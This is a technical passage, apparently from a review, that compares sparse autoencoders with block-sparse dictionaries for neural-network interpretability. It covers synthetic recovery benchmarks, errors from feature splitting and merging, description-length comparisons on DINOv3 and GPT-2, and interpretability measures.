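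Good reconstruction isn't enough to pass this check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active in each activation. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active ones. Three of the four types explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. A more flexible encoder doesn't necessarily help. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that SAEs that choose their atoms one at a time by matching pursuit used the interference between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features themselves. A block is more flexible than an atom, so a block dictionary could improve its reconstructions in a similar way.

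### How to score recovery

Fel and colleagues match each feature to the block whose firing best predicts when the feature is present. They then take the test activations that contain the feature, set all other blocks to zero, and compare the block's output $\hat m_i$ with the feature's true contribution $m_i$:

$$R^2_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_i^{(j)} - \hat m_i^{(j)} \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_i^{(j)} - \bar m_i \rVert^2}.$$

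The sums run over the activations that contain the feature, and $\bar m_i$ is its average contribution. Exact recovery scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0. An SAE is scored on its best-fitting atoms, using as many as the feature has dimensions, so an SAE that captures a circle with two atoms can score 1.

Other matching rules can give different results. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a study that compared SAEs with the true features by the directions of their atoms and by when the atoms fired. The SAEs scored best on the two measures at different numbers of active atoms. A comparison of dictionaries should therefore choose one rule in advance.

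The score is also limited for counting because it uses only activations that contain the feature, and so does not measure what the block does on other activations. Suppose three unrelated lines share a three-dimensional block, and each activation contains four of 128 features. When one line is present, each of the other two is present with probability only 3/127. The block then adds an unwanted contribution in about 5% of these activations, and if all contributions have the same average size, each line still scores about 0.95. To detect merging, one has to count how many features match the same block.

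### Recovery of lines and curved features

Fel and colleagues' benchmark has 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half are line segments, and the rest are circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices, each in a random subspace. Fel and colleagues scaled all features to the same average size, because a Swiss roll has large coordinates and would otherwise take up much of a dictionary's capacity. Each of the 300,000 training activations is a noiseless sum of four features. For each dictionary, Fel and colleagues tried a range of settings and reported the best.

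| Dictionary | Mean $R^2$ | Mean $R^2$ after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers (three versions) | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

A least-squares fit given the true subspaces and the active features scored 0.99, so the blocks came close to the upper limit. The repaired SMixAE has no rectifier and makes its selection separately for each activation. The repaired mixture adds up contributions from the few subspaces that best fit an activation, with the contributions fitted jointly by least squares. The large improvement suggests that the original mixture had found useful subspaces and that its main fault was how it combined them.

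These averages combine lines and curved features, so they don't show whether an SAE scores differently on the two. An SAE could average 0.53 by scoring 0.53 on every feature, or by scoring 1 on the lines and 0.06 on the curved features. Its failures would indicate which features are multidimensional only in the second case. A calibration study should report the two kinds separately.

In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (November 2026), Chang and Krutsylo rebuilt the benchmark from its description and trained the released block dictionaries on it with three random seeds. Each dictionary had 256 blocks of four directions. The vanilla version scored 0.968 on average and the group lasso version 0.933, in line with the original results, but the Grassmannian version scored only 0.868. Its tied encoder cannot subtract interference, which probably explains much of the lower score. If three other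 features of unit size are present, they contribute an average squared length of $3r/128$ to a block of $r$ random directions, or about 9% for $r = 4$. Even with perfect blocks, the expected score would therefore be about 0.91.

### Grouped atoms and correlated features

Jerpelea and Ananthram (August 2026) made the test harder in two ways. They grouped the SAE's atoms after training, and they built a second dataset in which some features tend to fire together. Both datasets again consist of 64 lines and 64 curved features, with four present in each activation. The block dictionary was Grassmannian, with 256 blocks of three directions each and four blocks active at a time. The SAE had the same number of parameters and twelve active atoms.

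| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlations | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The single-atom score is low almost by construction, since one direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle and a third of a sphere's. The grouped scores are the fair comparison, and blocks still beat the best grouped SAE, by 0.12 on independent features and 0.18 on correlated ones. The lead differs even though half the features are curved in both datasets, so a larger lead on real activations could mean that more features are multidimensional, or only that the features are more strongly correlated.

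The score of 0.77 is also well below what Fel and colleagues reported for the same architecture on very similar data. Fel and colleagues chose the best of many settings, while Jerpelea and Ananthram fixed theirs in advance. The true features of a real model are unknown and can't guide the choice of settings, so the lower score may be more realistic.

### Errors that would bias a count

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. A single block nearly always recovered each line, sphere, helix and torus. How well the dictionaries recovered the other shapes, including circles, depended on the seed. Each feature needed one block, two blocks or more than eight to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8, and they counted more than eight as a failure. Every feature fitted into one block with at least one seed. But the errors fell almost entirely on curved features,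 so they don't cancel out in an estimate of prevalence.

When a feature splits, its two blocks usually cover nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, so each block of a split circle would look like a line. The atoms of an SAE tend instead to cover different regions of the manifold. Suppose a dictionary recovers all 64 lines, keeps 48 of the curved features whole and splits the other 16 in two. It then uses 144 units. If the halves look one-dimensional, 48 of the 144 units (33%) appear irreducible. If the halves still look multidimensional, as those of a higher-dimensional feature might, 80 units (56%) appear irreducible. The true share is 50%, so splitting can bias the estimate in either direction.

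The cause of splitting isn't fully clear. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks through training and saw both blocks in each pair begin to specialize in the same feature at around the third epoch, probably by learning its strongest axes. For a while the two subspaces overlapped about twice as much as random ones, and then they moved apart. Each block learns only from the activations on which it fires, which may reinforce any differences between the two. Once separated, each block covers variation that the other misses, so the training objective doesn't favor removing either.

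Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent splitting. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and with eight active blocks for four features, every feature split. This is a serious problem for language models because nobody knows how many features are active on a token, so a researcher who sets $k$ too high could split most of them.

Splitting may be less common with a free encoder. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only the Grassmannian version, and the vanilla version, which has a free encoder, did much better in Chang and Krutsylo's rerun. Dalili and Mahdavi, whose SASA dictionaries also have a free encoder, found that a single block covered nearly every feature that could fit into one. But they used about 12 million training activations, forty times as many as the other benchmarks, so the encoder may not be the only reason.

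The opposite error is merging several features into one block. Jerpelea and Ananthram found single blocks that explained up to three linear features, the most a block of three directions can hold. Such a block looks three-dimensional, and the merging barely affects the recovery score. The irreducibility test should detect it, because linear features that fire independently and seldom together form a mixture. The test is less reliable when the features are correlated.

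Mixing block sizes didn't solve either problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a dictionary with 128 blocks of one direction, 38 of two and 90 of three, and tried four selection rules:

- Ranking by norm favoured the large blocks, which took most of the lines, while recovery of the curved features collapsed.
- Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured the small blocks instead. If all features have the same average size, this rule makes a three-dimensional feature look 42% weaker than a line.
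- Subtracting a penalty proportional to the block's size failed in a similar way, although they could tune its strength.
- A JumpReLU dictionary with a penalty on the number of active units also failed.

On the synthetic data, the measured loss was lower with a correct assignment of features to blocks than with blocks of equal size, but training did not find the correct assignment. A feature settles in a block during the first epochs, and moving it to another would raise the loss for a long time. The size of the block where a feature ends up therefore does not measure the feature's dimension.

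The rank of a block's weights can also overstate a feature's dimension. In Dalili and Mahdavi's test, it averaged 4.2 for one-dimensional features even with the rank penalty, so counting blocks with a rank above two would probably classify most of these features as multidimensional. This is partly because the weights determine what a block could contribute, not what it usually does. In a Grassmannian block of ten directions, all ten singular values are equal, so the same measure would give nine for any feature. The rank of the block's actual contributions should be closer to the feature's true dimension, because the spare directions contribute only interference. Even then, the threshold should be based on the ranks measured for features known to be one-dimensional.

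### Tournament selection and guided blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram address splitting with a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. It goes through the blocks in order of their norms and skips any block whose overlap with an already accepted one exceeds 0.1, until it has $k$ blocks. The overlap measure compares only the directions that the blocks use. Two blocks that share a feature therefore cannot fire together, and which of them wins varies from one activation to the next. Each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone, so the two become more alike. When their overlap passes 0.5, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. The tournament begins only after about 16 epochs, because many blocks that overlap early in training later settle on different features.

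On the correlated dataset, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. The features in that dataset lie in random subspaces, which rarely overlap much. If related features in a real model have overlapping subspaces, the rule could exclude a block that represents a separate feature, so that features are merged instead of split.

Chang and Krutsylo use labels instead. In their synthetic experiment, they assigned one block to each of the 128 features and initialized it with the four strongest directions among the activations that contained the feature. After 40 epochs of ordinary training, they added losses that rewarded each block for firing when its feature was present and for reproducing the feature's true contribution. Mean recovery was 98.2%, compared with 96.8% for the vanilla version, and every feature scored above 0.90 with all three seeds. Helices had the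 lowest average, at 97.2%, and lines the highest, at 98.8%.

This shows that a block dictionary of this size can represent the whole mix correctly, so the failures of unguided dictionaries come from training, not from a lack of capacity. Guidance can't be used to estimate prevalence, though, because it requires knowing the features in advance. On the vision model DINOv3, where outlines of labelled objects stood in for true features, guidance raised the share of the contrast between an object and its background that a single block could reconstruct from 21% to 43%, while explained variance fell from 80% to 77%. The labels also determined what many of the blocks represented, so counting those blocks would partly be counting the labels.

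### How the result depends on feature dimension

Dalili and Mahdavi's other synthetic test, with features of 1 to 16 dimensions, comes closest to showing how the result of a comparison would change with the mix of features. The SAE and the block dictionary had the same number of directions and active coordinates. The block dictionary always had four active blocks, matching the number of features present. The table shows how much variance each dictionary explained within a feature's own subspace.

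| Feature dimension | SAE, 64 active | Blocks of 16, 64 active | SAE, 32 active | Blocks of 8, 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 96.6% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 94.6% | 97.8% | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 95.6% | 47.1% | 83.0% |

The SAE is always better on one-dimensional features, so blocks need enough multidimensional ones to make up the difference. Consider a layer in which a share $q$ of the active features have eight dimensions and the rest have one. With 64 active coordinates, blocks lose 1.7 points on each line and gain 1.8 on each eight-dimensional feature, so they reconstruct better overall only if

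$$1.8\,q > 1.7\,(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \quad q > 49\%.$$

The threshold is 68% for four-dimensional features. With 32 active coordinates, blocks never outperform the SAE on four-dimensional features, and the threshold for eight-dimensional features is 90%. It drops to 18% for sixteen-dimensional features, which the SAE no longer has the capacity to represent.

These thresholds are rough because the scores come from one mix and would change with another. The scores do show that an SAE can reconstruct a layer better than blocks do, even when half of the active features are multidimensional. Which method reconstructs better also depends on the budget and the block size, so a calibration has to use the same settings as the real comparison.

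### The missing control

The data in all of these benchmarks are sums of a few features from low-dimensional subspaces, the same model from which Fel and colleagues derived block sparsity. The benchmarks also give the block dictionary roughly the right number of active blocks. Its high scores therefore show that it can find multidimensional features where they exist, but not what it would do if there were none.

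The control is a dataset that contains only one-dimensional features, many of them correlated. The true prevalence of multidimensional features is then zero, so any advantage for blocks is a false positive. The correlation is essential because grouping features that fire independently does little to improve a dictionary. Jerpelea and Ananthram's correlated dataset can't be used as this control because half of its features are curved.

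We have good reason to expect false positives. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer atoms than there are features mixes correlated features together, and does so more the narrower it is. They consider it almost certain that language models have correlated features and that SAEs trained on them have fewer atoms than there are features. An atom that mixes two features reconstructs each of them badly, which limits how much the SAE gains, whereas a block can hold both exactly, in separate directions, using only one active place.

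Suitable data already exist. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in short stretches of Wikipedia text. They trained an autoencoder to compress each list $f$ of zeros and ones into a much shorter vector $Wf$ and to reconstruct the list from it:

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

The compressed vector is a sum of one fixed direction for each word present, so every feature is one-dimensional by construction. Yet when the vectors had 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order along their two main axes. The reconstruction of word $i$ explains why. Before the ReLU, it is

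$$\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle f_j + b_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of word $i$. If two words often occur together, a positive inner product between their directions makes each help to reconstruct the other. Months that are close in the calendar tend to occur in the same texts, so their directions end up close together. Such arrangements also need smaller weights, which is why weight decay, a penalty on large weights, encourages them.

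The ring depends on how much the network has to compress the features. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle, the ring appeared when the vectors had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, they were all perpendicular to each other.

A block that covered the plane of the months would look much like the weekday circle in a language model. It would even contain intermediate points, because a text that mentions both June and July gives a point between the two. The length of these points could help to separate a circular feature from a ring of directions, provided that the feature's intensity doesn't vary too much. On an ideal ring of unit vectors 30° apart, the sum of two neighbours has a length of 1.93, whereas a value halfway between them on a true circle has a length of 1.

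Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark would make a second control. It has 16,384 one-dimensional features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, a hierarchy and very unequal firing rates. Their standard dictionaries have only 4,096 atoms, so the conditions for merging are present.

One could turn the control into a calibration by replacing a growing share of the features with curved ones that have the same firing rates, variances and correlations, and training both kinds of dictionary on each mix. Plotting the blocks' lead against the share of curved features would show which shares are compatible with the lead found in a real model. The plot would have to use measures that can be computed on real activations, such as overall reconstruction error, because the recovery score requires knowing the true features.

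As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a block dictionary on purely one-dimensional correlated features or varied the true share of multidimensional features. The two benchmarks with curved features both fix that share at one half, so they test only that value.

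## Comparing reconstruction and sparsity on equal terms

On real activations, either atoms or blocks can reconstruct better. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of dictionary on three models that predict driving scenes and choose a car's actions. Averaged over nine layers, a vanilla block dictionary explained 75% of the variance and a TopK SAE explained 68%. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found that SAEs reconstructed slightly better than blocks. This need not mean that the models store features differently, because only the GPT-2 study described each activation with the same number of values in both dictionaries, 120. In the driving models, both dictionaries had 64 active units, but each block had four directions, so the block dictionary used 256 values and the SAE used 64.

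Reconstruction alone can't show how common irreducible features are. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on the vision model DINOv3 and found that explained variance rose with the number of blocks, the number of active blocks and the size of each block. The effect of block size is weak evidence about the features, because larger blocks can help whatever the data. If the encoder is unconstrained, a dictionary with blocks of four can copy one with blocks of three by leaving the fourth direction unused, so its best reconstruction is at least as good.

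This trend does not always appear in short training runs. In runs of 2,400 updates on three layers, Tao and colleagues saw no gain from increasing the number of blocks from 1,024 to 2,048 or 4,096, and on one of the layers the explained variance peaked at 16 directions per block. The larger dictionaries probably needed more training.

### Which quantities to match

If a dictionary has $G$ blocks of $r$ directions each, and $k$ blocks are active, its decoder has $Gr$ directions and $kr$ coordinates are active. There are at least five ways to match an SAE to this dictionary, and each biases the comparison.

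| Quantity matched | What still differs | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the decoder | The SAE has $r$ times as many units | SAE, if most features are one-dimensional |
| Active coordinates | The SAE can combine any atoms it likes | SAE |
| Active units | Each active block has $r$ coordinates | Blocks |
| Parameters | A tied encoder leaves room for twice as many directions | Blocks, if only they have a tied encoder |
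| Training tokens | One dictionary may learn faster | Whichever learns faster |

Dalili and Mahdavi matched directions, active coordinates and training tokens all at once, which is a hard test for blocks. An SAE that allows negative coefficients could use the same directions as the block dictionary and activate the same ones, but it could also activate any other combination. Its best reconstruction is therefore at least as good, whatever the features are like, and if it does worse, the cause must be its encoder or its training. The blocks reconstructed GPT-2's activations slightly worse, which is about what one would expect and is little evidence about GPT-2's features. The training also differed a little, since only the block dictionary had normalized inputs and a learning rate that rose gradually at the start.

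Matching the number of active units instead favors blocks, because each block has several coordinates. All the SAEs that Tao and colleagues trained had about 64 active units, so it is unclear how much of the blocks' seven-point lead comes from having four times as many coordinates.

The encoder can matter as much as the choice of unit. Tao and colleagues also tried a block dictionary that encodes its own reconstruction error, corrects the coordinates and then selects the blocks again. On the smaller of their two training sets, this correction raised explained variance by 7.3 percentage points without changing the number of blocks, their size or how many were active. The block dictionary without the correction led the SAE by the same amount on that data. A fair comparison should therefore give both dictionaries the same kind of encoder.

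### Description length

Instead of matching one quantity and letting the others vary, one can convert all of them into bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed this as a way to choose between SAEs. They imagine sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the SAE's coefficients, and the friend uses the decoder to rebuild the activations. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits at a given accuracy. With $L_0$ active atoms out of $D$ and $B$ bits for each coefficient, an activation takes at most about

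$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, because the sender has to name each active atom and give its value. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 65 active atoms out of 25,000 and 7 bits per coefficient, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376.

Extreme sparsity is expensive too. A dictionary with a separate atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have only one active atom, but naming it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, which is the product of the two terms in the bracket instead of their sum.)

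A smaller example shows why counting active units can mislead. Suppose two on-off features each occur independently on 10% of inputs. An SAE can give each feature an atom, or it can use three atoms, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-atom version has fewer active atoms on average, 0.19 compared with 0.20, but a slightly longer description, 0.954 bits compared with 0.938. Choosing an SAE by sparsity instead of description length would therefore favor splitting the features.

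Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one that gave the shortest description had intermediate sparsity, and its atoms looked like pen strokes. The atoms of sparser SAEs resembled whole digits, and those of denser SAEs resembled small fragments.

Fel and colleagues extended the method to blocks. In their version, the length of an activation's description, when the receiver may end up with an error of $\delta$ per dimension, is

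$$L_\delta = \underbrace{\log_2\binom{G}{k}}_{\text{which blocks}} + \underbrace{\sum_{g} p_g \sum_{j=1}^{r} \tfrac12\Big(\log_2 \frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\Big)_+}_{\text{their values}} + \underbrace{\sum_{a=1}^{d} \tfrac12\Big(\log_2 \frac{\lambda_a}{\delta}\Big)_+}_{\text{the residual}} + \underbrace{\frac{G\,r\,(d-r)}{2N}\log_2 N}_{\text{the dictionary}} .$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to pick out $k$ blocks from $G$. In the second, $p_g$ is how often block $g$ fires, and $\sigma_{gj}^2$ are the variances of its coordinates along their main axes when it does. The residual $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of $x$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and $\lambda_a$ are its variances along its own main axes. The subscript $+$ sets negative values to zero. A Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$ takes $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits to send with permitted error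 $\delta$, so halving $\delta$ adds half a bit per coordinate. A coordinate whose variance is below $\delta$ needs no bits.

Because the sender also transmits the residual, every dictionary reaches the same final accuracy, but a poor one needs more bits. The bits in the residual have no interpretation, and two dictionaries could have equally long descriptions even if one explains much more of the activation. A study should therefore report the four terms separately as well as their sum.

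The last term divides the bits needed to encode the dictionary by the $N$ tokens that use it. Other work leaves this term out; *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), for example, treats the parameters as shared infrastructure. The term hardly matters for Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionaries, because over their 300 million training tokens it adds about 0.9 bits per token for both atoms and blocks. Over a million tokens, it would add nearly 190 bits per token.

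### The cost of naming the active units

The GPT-2 dictionaries show how strongly the first term favours blocks. The SAE has 120 active atoms out of 24,576, and the block dictionary has 20 active blocks out of 4,096, each with six directions. Naming the active units takes

$$\log_2\binom{24576}{120} \approx 1090 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2\binom{4096}{20} \approx 180 \text{ bits}.$$

An index takes about nine bits in both cases, but the SAE needs six times as many indices. With 180 bits, it could use only 15 atoms.

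Most of this saving of about 910 bits follows from the format. If we put the SAE's atoms into groups of six at random and allowed 20 active groups, the names would also take 180 bits. But the groups would be nearly useless, because the 120 atoms that the SAE activates would typically be scattered over about 119 of them, and choosing only 20 would leave most of the activation in the residual. The saving is therefore real only if the directions in a block are often needed together, which the other terms reflect.

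The naming term is also longer than necessary because it treats every combination of units as equally likely. Suppose that half of the SAE's 120 active atoms always come from a set of 240 very frequent ones. A code that used this fact would need about 790 bits for the names instead of 1,090. Similarly, if six atoms always fired together, a code could name all six with the bits needed for one. A study that uses the simple formula counts this kind of co-firing in favor of blocks but not in favor of the SAE, even though the SAE's atoms also fire together.

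The other terms are no smaller for curved features. The formula treats the coordinates in a block as Gaussian, so a circle takes as many bits as a filled disc with the same variances, even though a single angle is enough to specify a position on the circle. But putting two one-dimensional features that always fire together in one block saves a name, or about nine bits, even if their values are independent and the block is therefore reducible. A shorter description with blocks is evidence that some directions belong together, but it doesn't show that they form an irreducible feature.

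### The DINOv3 study

Fel and colleagues applied this measure to the final layer of DINOv3, where each image patch has an activation with 768 dimensions. To decide how accurate the description had to be, they rounded the activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear probes, simple classifiers trained beforehand and kept fixed. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until the explained variance fell below about 0.8. Depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. The main results therefore allow an error of 20% of the variance, and the study also covers 10%, 5% and 1%.

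They trained their three designs (vanilla, Grassmannian and group lasso) with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks of 1 to 32 directions each, and with 8 to 64 blocks active. They excluded any dictionary with more than 160,000 directions or 400 active coordinates, leaving 96 dictionaries for each design.

For the Grassmannian version, blocks needed fewer bits than atoms for every number of blocks and active blocks. The description was shortest with two to four directions per block, and the best block size fell somewhat as the number of blocks grew. For the vanilla version, the best size was between one and three. Fel and colleagues say that blocks needed fewer bits there too, but where the best size is one, the SAE has the shortest description. The group lasso version tolerated the largest blocks but left more in the residual. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse,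 and they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

The difference between the designs matters because each is compared with its own one-dimensional version. In the Grassmannian results, the SAE has a tied encoder, which cannot correct for interference between atoms. The SAE in the vanilla results has a free encoder, and there the advantage of blocks is less clear. The strongest evidence for blocks therefore comes from the comparison with the weaker SAE.

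The units of measurement may explain part of the difference, though, which would have disadvantaged the vanilla blocks. The vanilla version limits the overall size of each decoder block, so four equally long directions can each have a length of at most one half. The coordinates must then be twice as large to produce the same contribution. Because the formula uses the variances of the coordinates rather than the contributions, this adds one bit per active coordinate, or 256 bits with 64 active blocks. Using the variances of the contributions would avoid the problem.

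Fel and colleagues replaced $\tfrac12(\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta))_+$ with the smooth expression $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$ to keep the results from jumping as a variance crosses the permitted error. With this change, a residual that exactly meets the accuracy target in all 768 dimensions takes 384 bits to encode instead of none. A dictionary can therefore keep shortening the description by reconstructing more accurately than the task requires.

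### What stayed fixed as the blocks grew

Each curve in the DINOv3 results fixes the number of blocks and the number of active blocks and increases only the block size. With 32,768 blocks and 64 of them active, going from atoms to blocks of four raises the number of directions from 32,768 to 131,072 and the number of active coordinates from 64 to 256. The description gets shorter along a curve because the bits saved on the residual exceed the bits added by the extra values and the larger dictionary. The naming term, which Fel and colleagues call the most important one, does not contribute to this decrease because it stays constant, at 664 bits in this example.

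The format still helps indirectly, because the larger blocks add 192 coordinates without adding any indices to record. An SAE with 256 active atoms out of 32,768 would need about 2,155 bits to specify which atoms are active.

A rough calculation suggests that adding 192 coordinates does not necessarily shorten the description. Suppose that we add three random directions to each of the 64 active atoms, and that the residual is spread evenly over the 768 dimensions with a variance equal to the permitted error. The new directions capture about a quarter of the residual's variance, which clearly improves reconstruction. With the smooth formula, the residual term falls by 74 bits, but the values of the new coordinates take 96 bits. Unstructured coordinates can therefore increase explained variance while making the description longer. The blocks on DINOv3 must have captured real structure, although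 it could consist of one-dimensional features that occur together.

The dictionary term counts against larger blocks on these curves, because they contain more directions. Spread over 100 million patches, it is about 3 bits per patch for 32,768 atoms and 13 for the same number of blocks of four. Over a million patches, it would be 250 and 1,000 bits, which is enough to change the result. Studies should therefore spread the term over a realistic number of patches and state that number.

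Since blocks did better for every tested number of active units, the best Grassmannian dictionary also beat the best SAE of the same design in the grid. But the SAE never had more than 64 active atoms, while some block dictionaries had 384 active coordinates. Because specifying which atoms are active takes a lot of information, 64 may well be enough, but the study would have to test denser SAEs to show this.

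The grid also contains dictionaries that would allow a stricter comparison. These four have the same number of directions (32,768) and of active coordinates (64):

| Directions per block | Blocks | Active blocks | Bits for names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 64 | 664 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 32 | 330 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 16 | 164 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 8 | 81 |

Identifying the active blocks takes much less information, but blocks have less freedom to choose their directions, so this comparison would show how much larger the residual becomes with that restriction. Fel and colleagues instead compare dictionaries along curves of reconstruction against sparsity.

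Tao and colleagues used the same formula on the driving models, with 1,024 blocks of 4, 8, 16 or 32 directions and 64 active. Blocks of four gave the shortest description on all three layers they tested, at every accuracy and under 216 variations of the assumptions. However, four was the smallest size they tried. The result confirms that large blocks are wasteful, but it doesn't show that blocks are better than atoms, because this part of the study didn't include an SAE.

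### Controls for a convincing comparison

The comparison needs an SAE that allows negative coefficients as well as a standard non-negative one. Fel and colleagues used such an SAE as their baseline, and one of the three SAEs that Tao and colleagues trained was of this kind. With only non-negative coefficients, 24,576 atoms could cover at most 12,288 lines, because each line needs one atom for each of its two directions. This matters most when the dictionaries being compared have equal numbers of directions. When they are compared in bits, the two kinds of SAE are almost even, because doubling the number of atoms adds one bit to each atom's index, and allowing negative coefficients adds one bit to each coefficient for its sign.

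Each dictionary should also have its own best settings. An SAE with as many active atoms as the block dictionary has coordinates is probably too dense, because every additional atom needs a name. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe a procedure that would avoid this:

1. Choose an error that the description may not exceed, either in the reconstruction or in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
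2. Train SAEs of many widths and sparsities, and keep those that stay within it.
3. Round their coefficients as coarsely as the permitted error allows.
4. Calculate the description lengths and choose the shortest.

Doing the same for block dictionaries, while also varying block size, would give one best description for each type of dictionary. The search should be equally thorough for both types, because the one with more attempts is more likely to produce a good result by luck.

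To find out how much of a saving comes from the format, one can group the atoms of a trained SAE at random, allow as many active groups as the block dictionary has blocks, and fit the coordinates as well as possible. Identifying the active units then takes the same number of bits for both, so any advantage of the block dictionary must come from the values and the residual. In related work, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a random control, replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and similar sparsity. The random encoder did worse than the plain activations on every task. If it had done as well as the trained one, the benefit would have come from sparse coding in general. The paper also specified in advance which results would count against its claim, and a study of blocks would benefit from doing the same.

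Random groups are a weak control, so a better one is to group atoms that tend to fire together. On the synthetic data of Jerpelea and Ananthram, such groups recovered features much better than single atoms did, though not as well as blocks. If these groups also matched the description length of blocks on real activations, the block dictionary would have found little beyond firing patterns already visible in the SAE. If blocks still did better, then training with blocks finds better directions, but the reason could still be one-dimensional features that occur together. To rule this out, we would need both synthetic activations without multidimensional features and an irreducibility test on the blocks.

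### Language models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the description lengths of blocks and SAEs on language-model activations. Block dictionaries have spread from vision models to driving models and, in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), to models that control robots, but description lengths for both blocks and atoms seem to exist only for DINOv3, a vision model. Those results may not carry over to language models, because language has no obvious counterpart to the position, orientation and lighting that vary continuously in images.

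For GPT-2, we can estimate part of the answer from Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionaries. If each coefficient takes 7 bits, plus a sign bit for those in blocks, the values take 840 bits for the SAE and 960 for the blocks. Adding the names brings the totals to about 1,930 bits for the SAE and 1,140 for the blocks. We still need to know how many more bits the residual takes with blocks. If the residual is spread evenly over the 768 dimensions and is well above the permitted error, doubling its variance adds 384 bits. The blocks would then lose their 790-bit advantage if they left about four times as much variance unexplained as the SAE. We can't calculate this term from the reported scores for how well GPT-2 predicts text from the reconstructions, because they don't measure unexplained variance.

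The blocks' apparent advantage of 790 bits could come entirely from giving the SAE more active atoms than it needs. The published GPT-2 SAE that Ayonrinde and colleagues used as their example is sparser, with 65 active atoms, and explains 93% of the variance. Their estimate of 1,405 bits includes the order in which the sender names the atoms, which the friend doesn't need. Without the order, the names take about 650 bits and the values 455, for a total of roughly 1,100, slightly less than the 1,140 for the blocks. This comparison is only approximate because the two dictionaries come from neighbouring layers.

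## Comparing interpretability and causal control

People use dictionaries to understand what a model represents and to change what it does, so it also matters how well a person can describe the units and how altering them changes the model's output. Researchers have made both comparisons with multidimensional units in language models, but most of the measures come from work on atoms, and a high score can mean something different for a block.

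### What the measures favour

To compute an automated explanation score, a language model reads texts on which a unit fires, writes a description of the unit, and uses it to predict which new texts will make the unit fire. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Because a block has several coordinates, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each block using only the length of its contribution. In a block that holds the weekday circle, the length shows whether a weekday is present, and the position on the circle shows which one. The description "days of the week" would predict the length well, but the position doesn't affect the score. An SAE with a separate atom for each day would score at least as well, because "Monday" is an easy description to apply, so explanation scores don't penalize splitting the circle into separate atoms.

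Interpretability scores can penalize breadth, however. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 blocks responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own part of the block. A description of the block has to cover all four, whether they form one feature or several that the block has merged, so a low score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Shafran and colleagues scored positions directly. For each of 50 activations, they compared its ten nearest neighbours within its region with the ten farthest points. Annotators called the position interpretable if the neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker in the far points. Measured by length, interpretable parts made up 96% of the mixture's decomposition and 29% of the SAEs'. The two figures aren't comparable, because a language model scored the SAE atoms by judging whether an existing description fitted the text. But the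 position test would work equally well for blocks.

Absorption occurs when a feature's main unit doesn't fire and other units represent the feature instead. For example, an atom for words starting with S might not fire on "short" because an atom for that word fires instead. The standard benchmark trains a probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in activation space for a given first letter. It then selects up to ten main units for the letter and measures how much the other units contribute along that direction. Mean absorption is the average share the other units contribute when the main units do not fully represent the letter. Full absorption is how often none of the main units fire and another unit contributes at least 40%.

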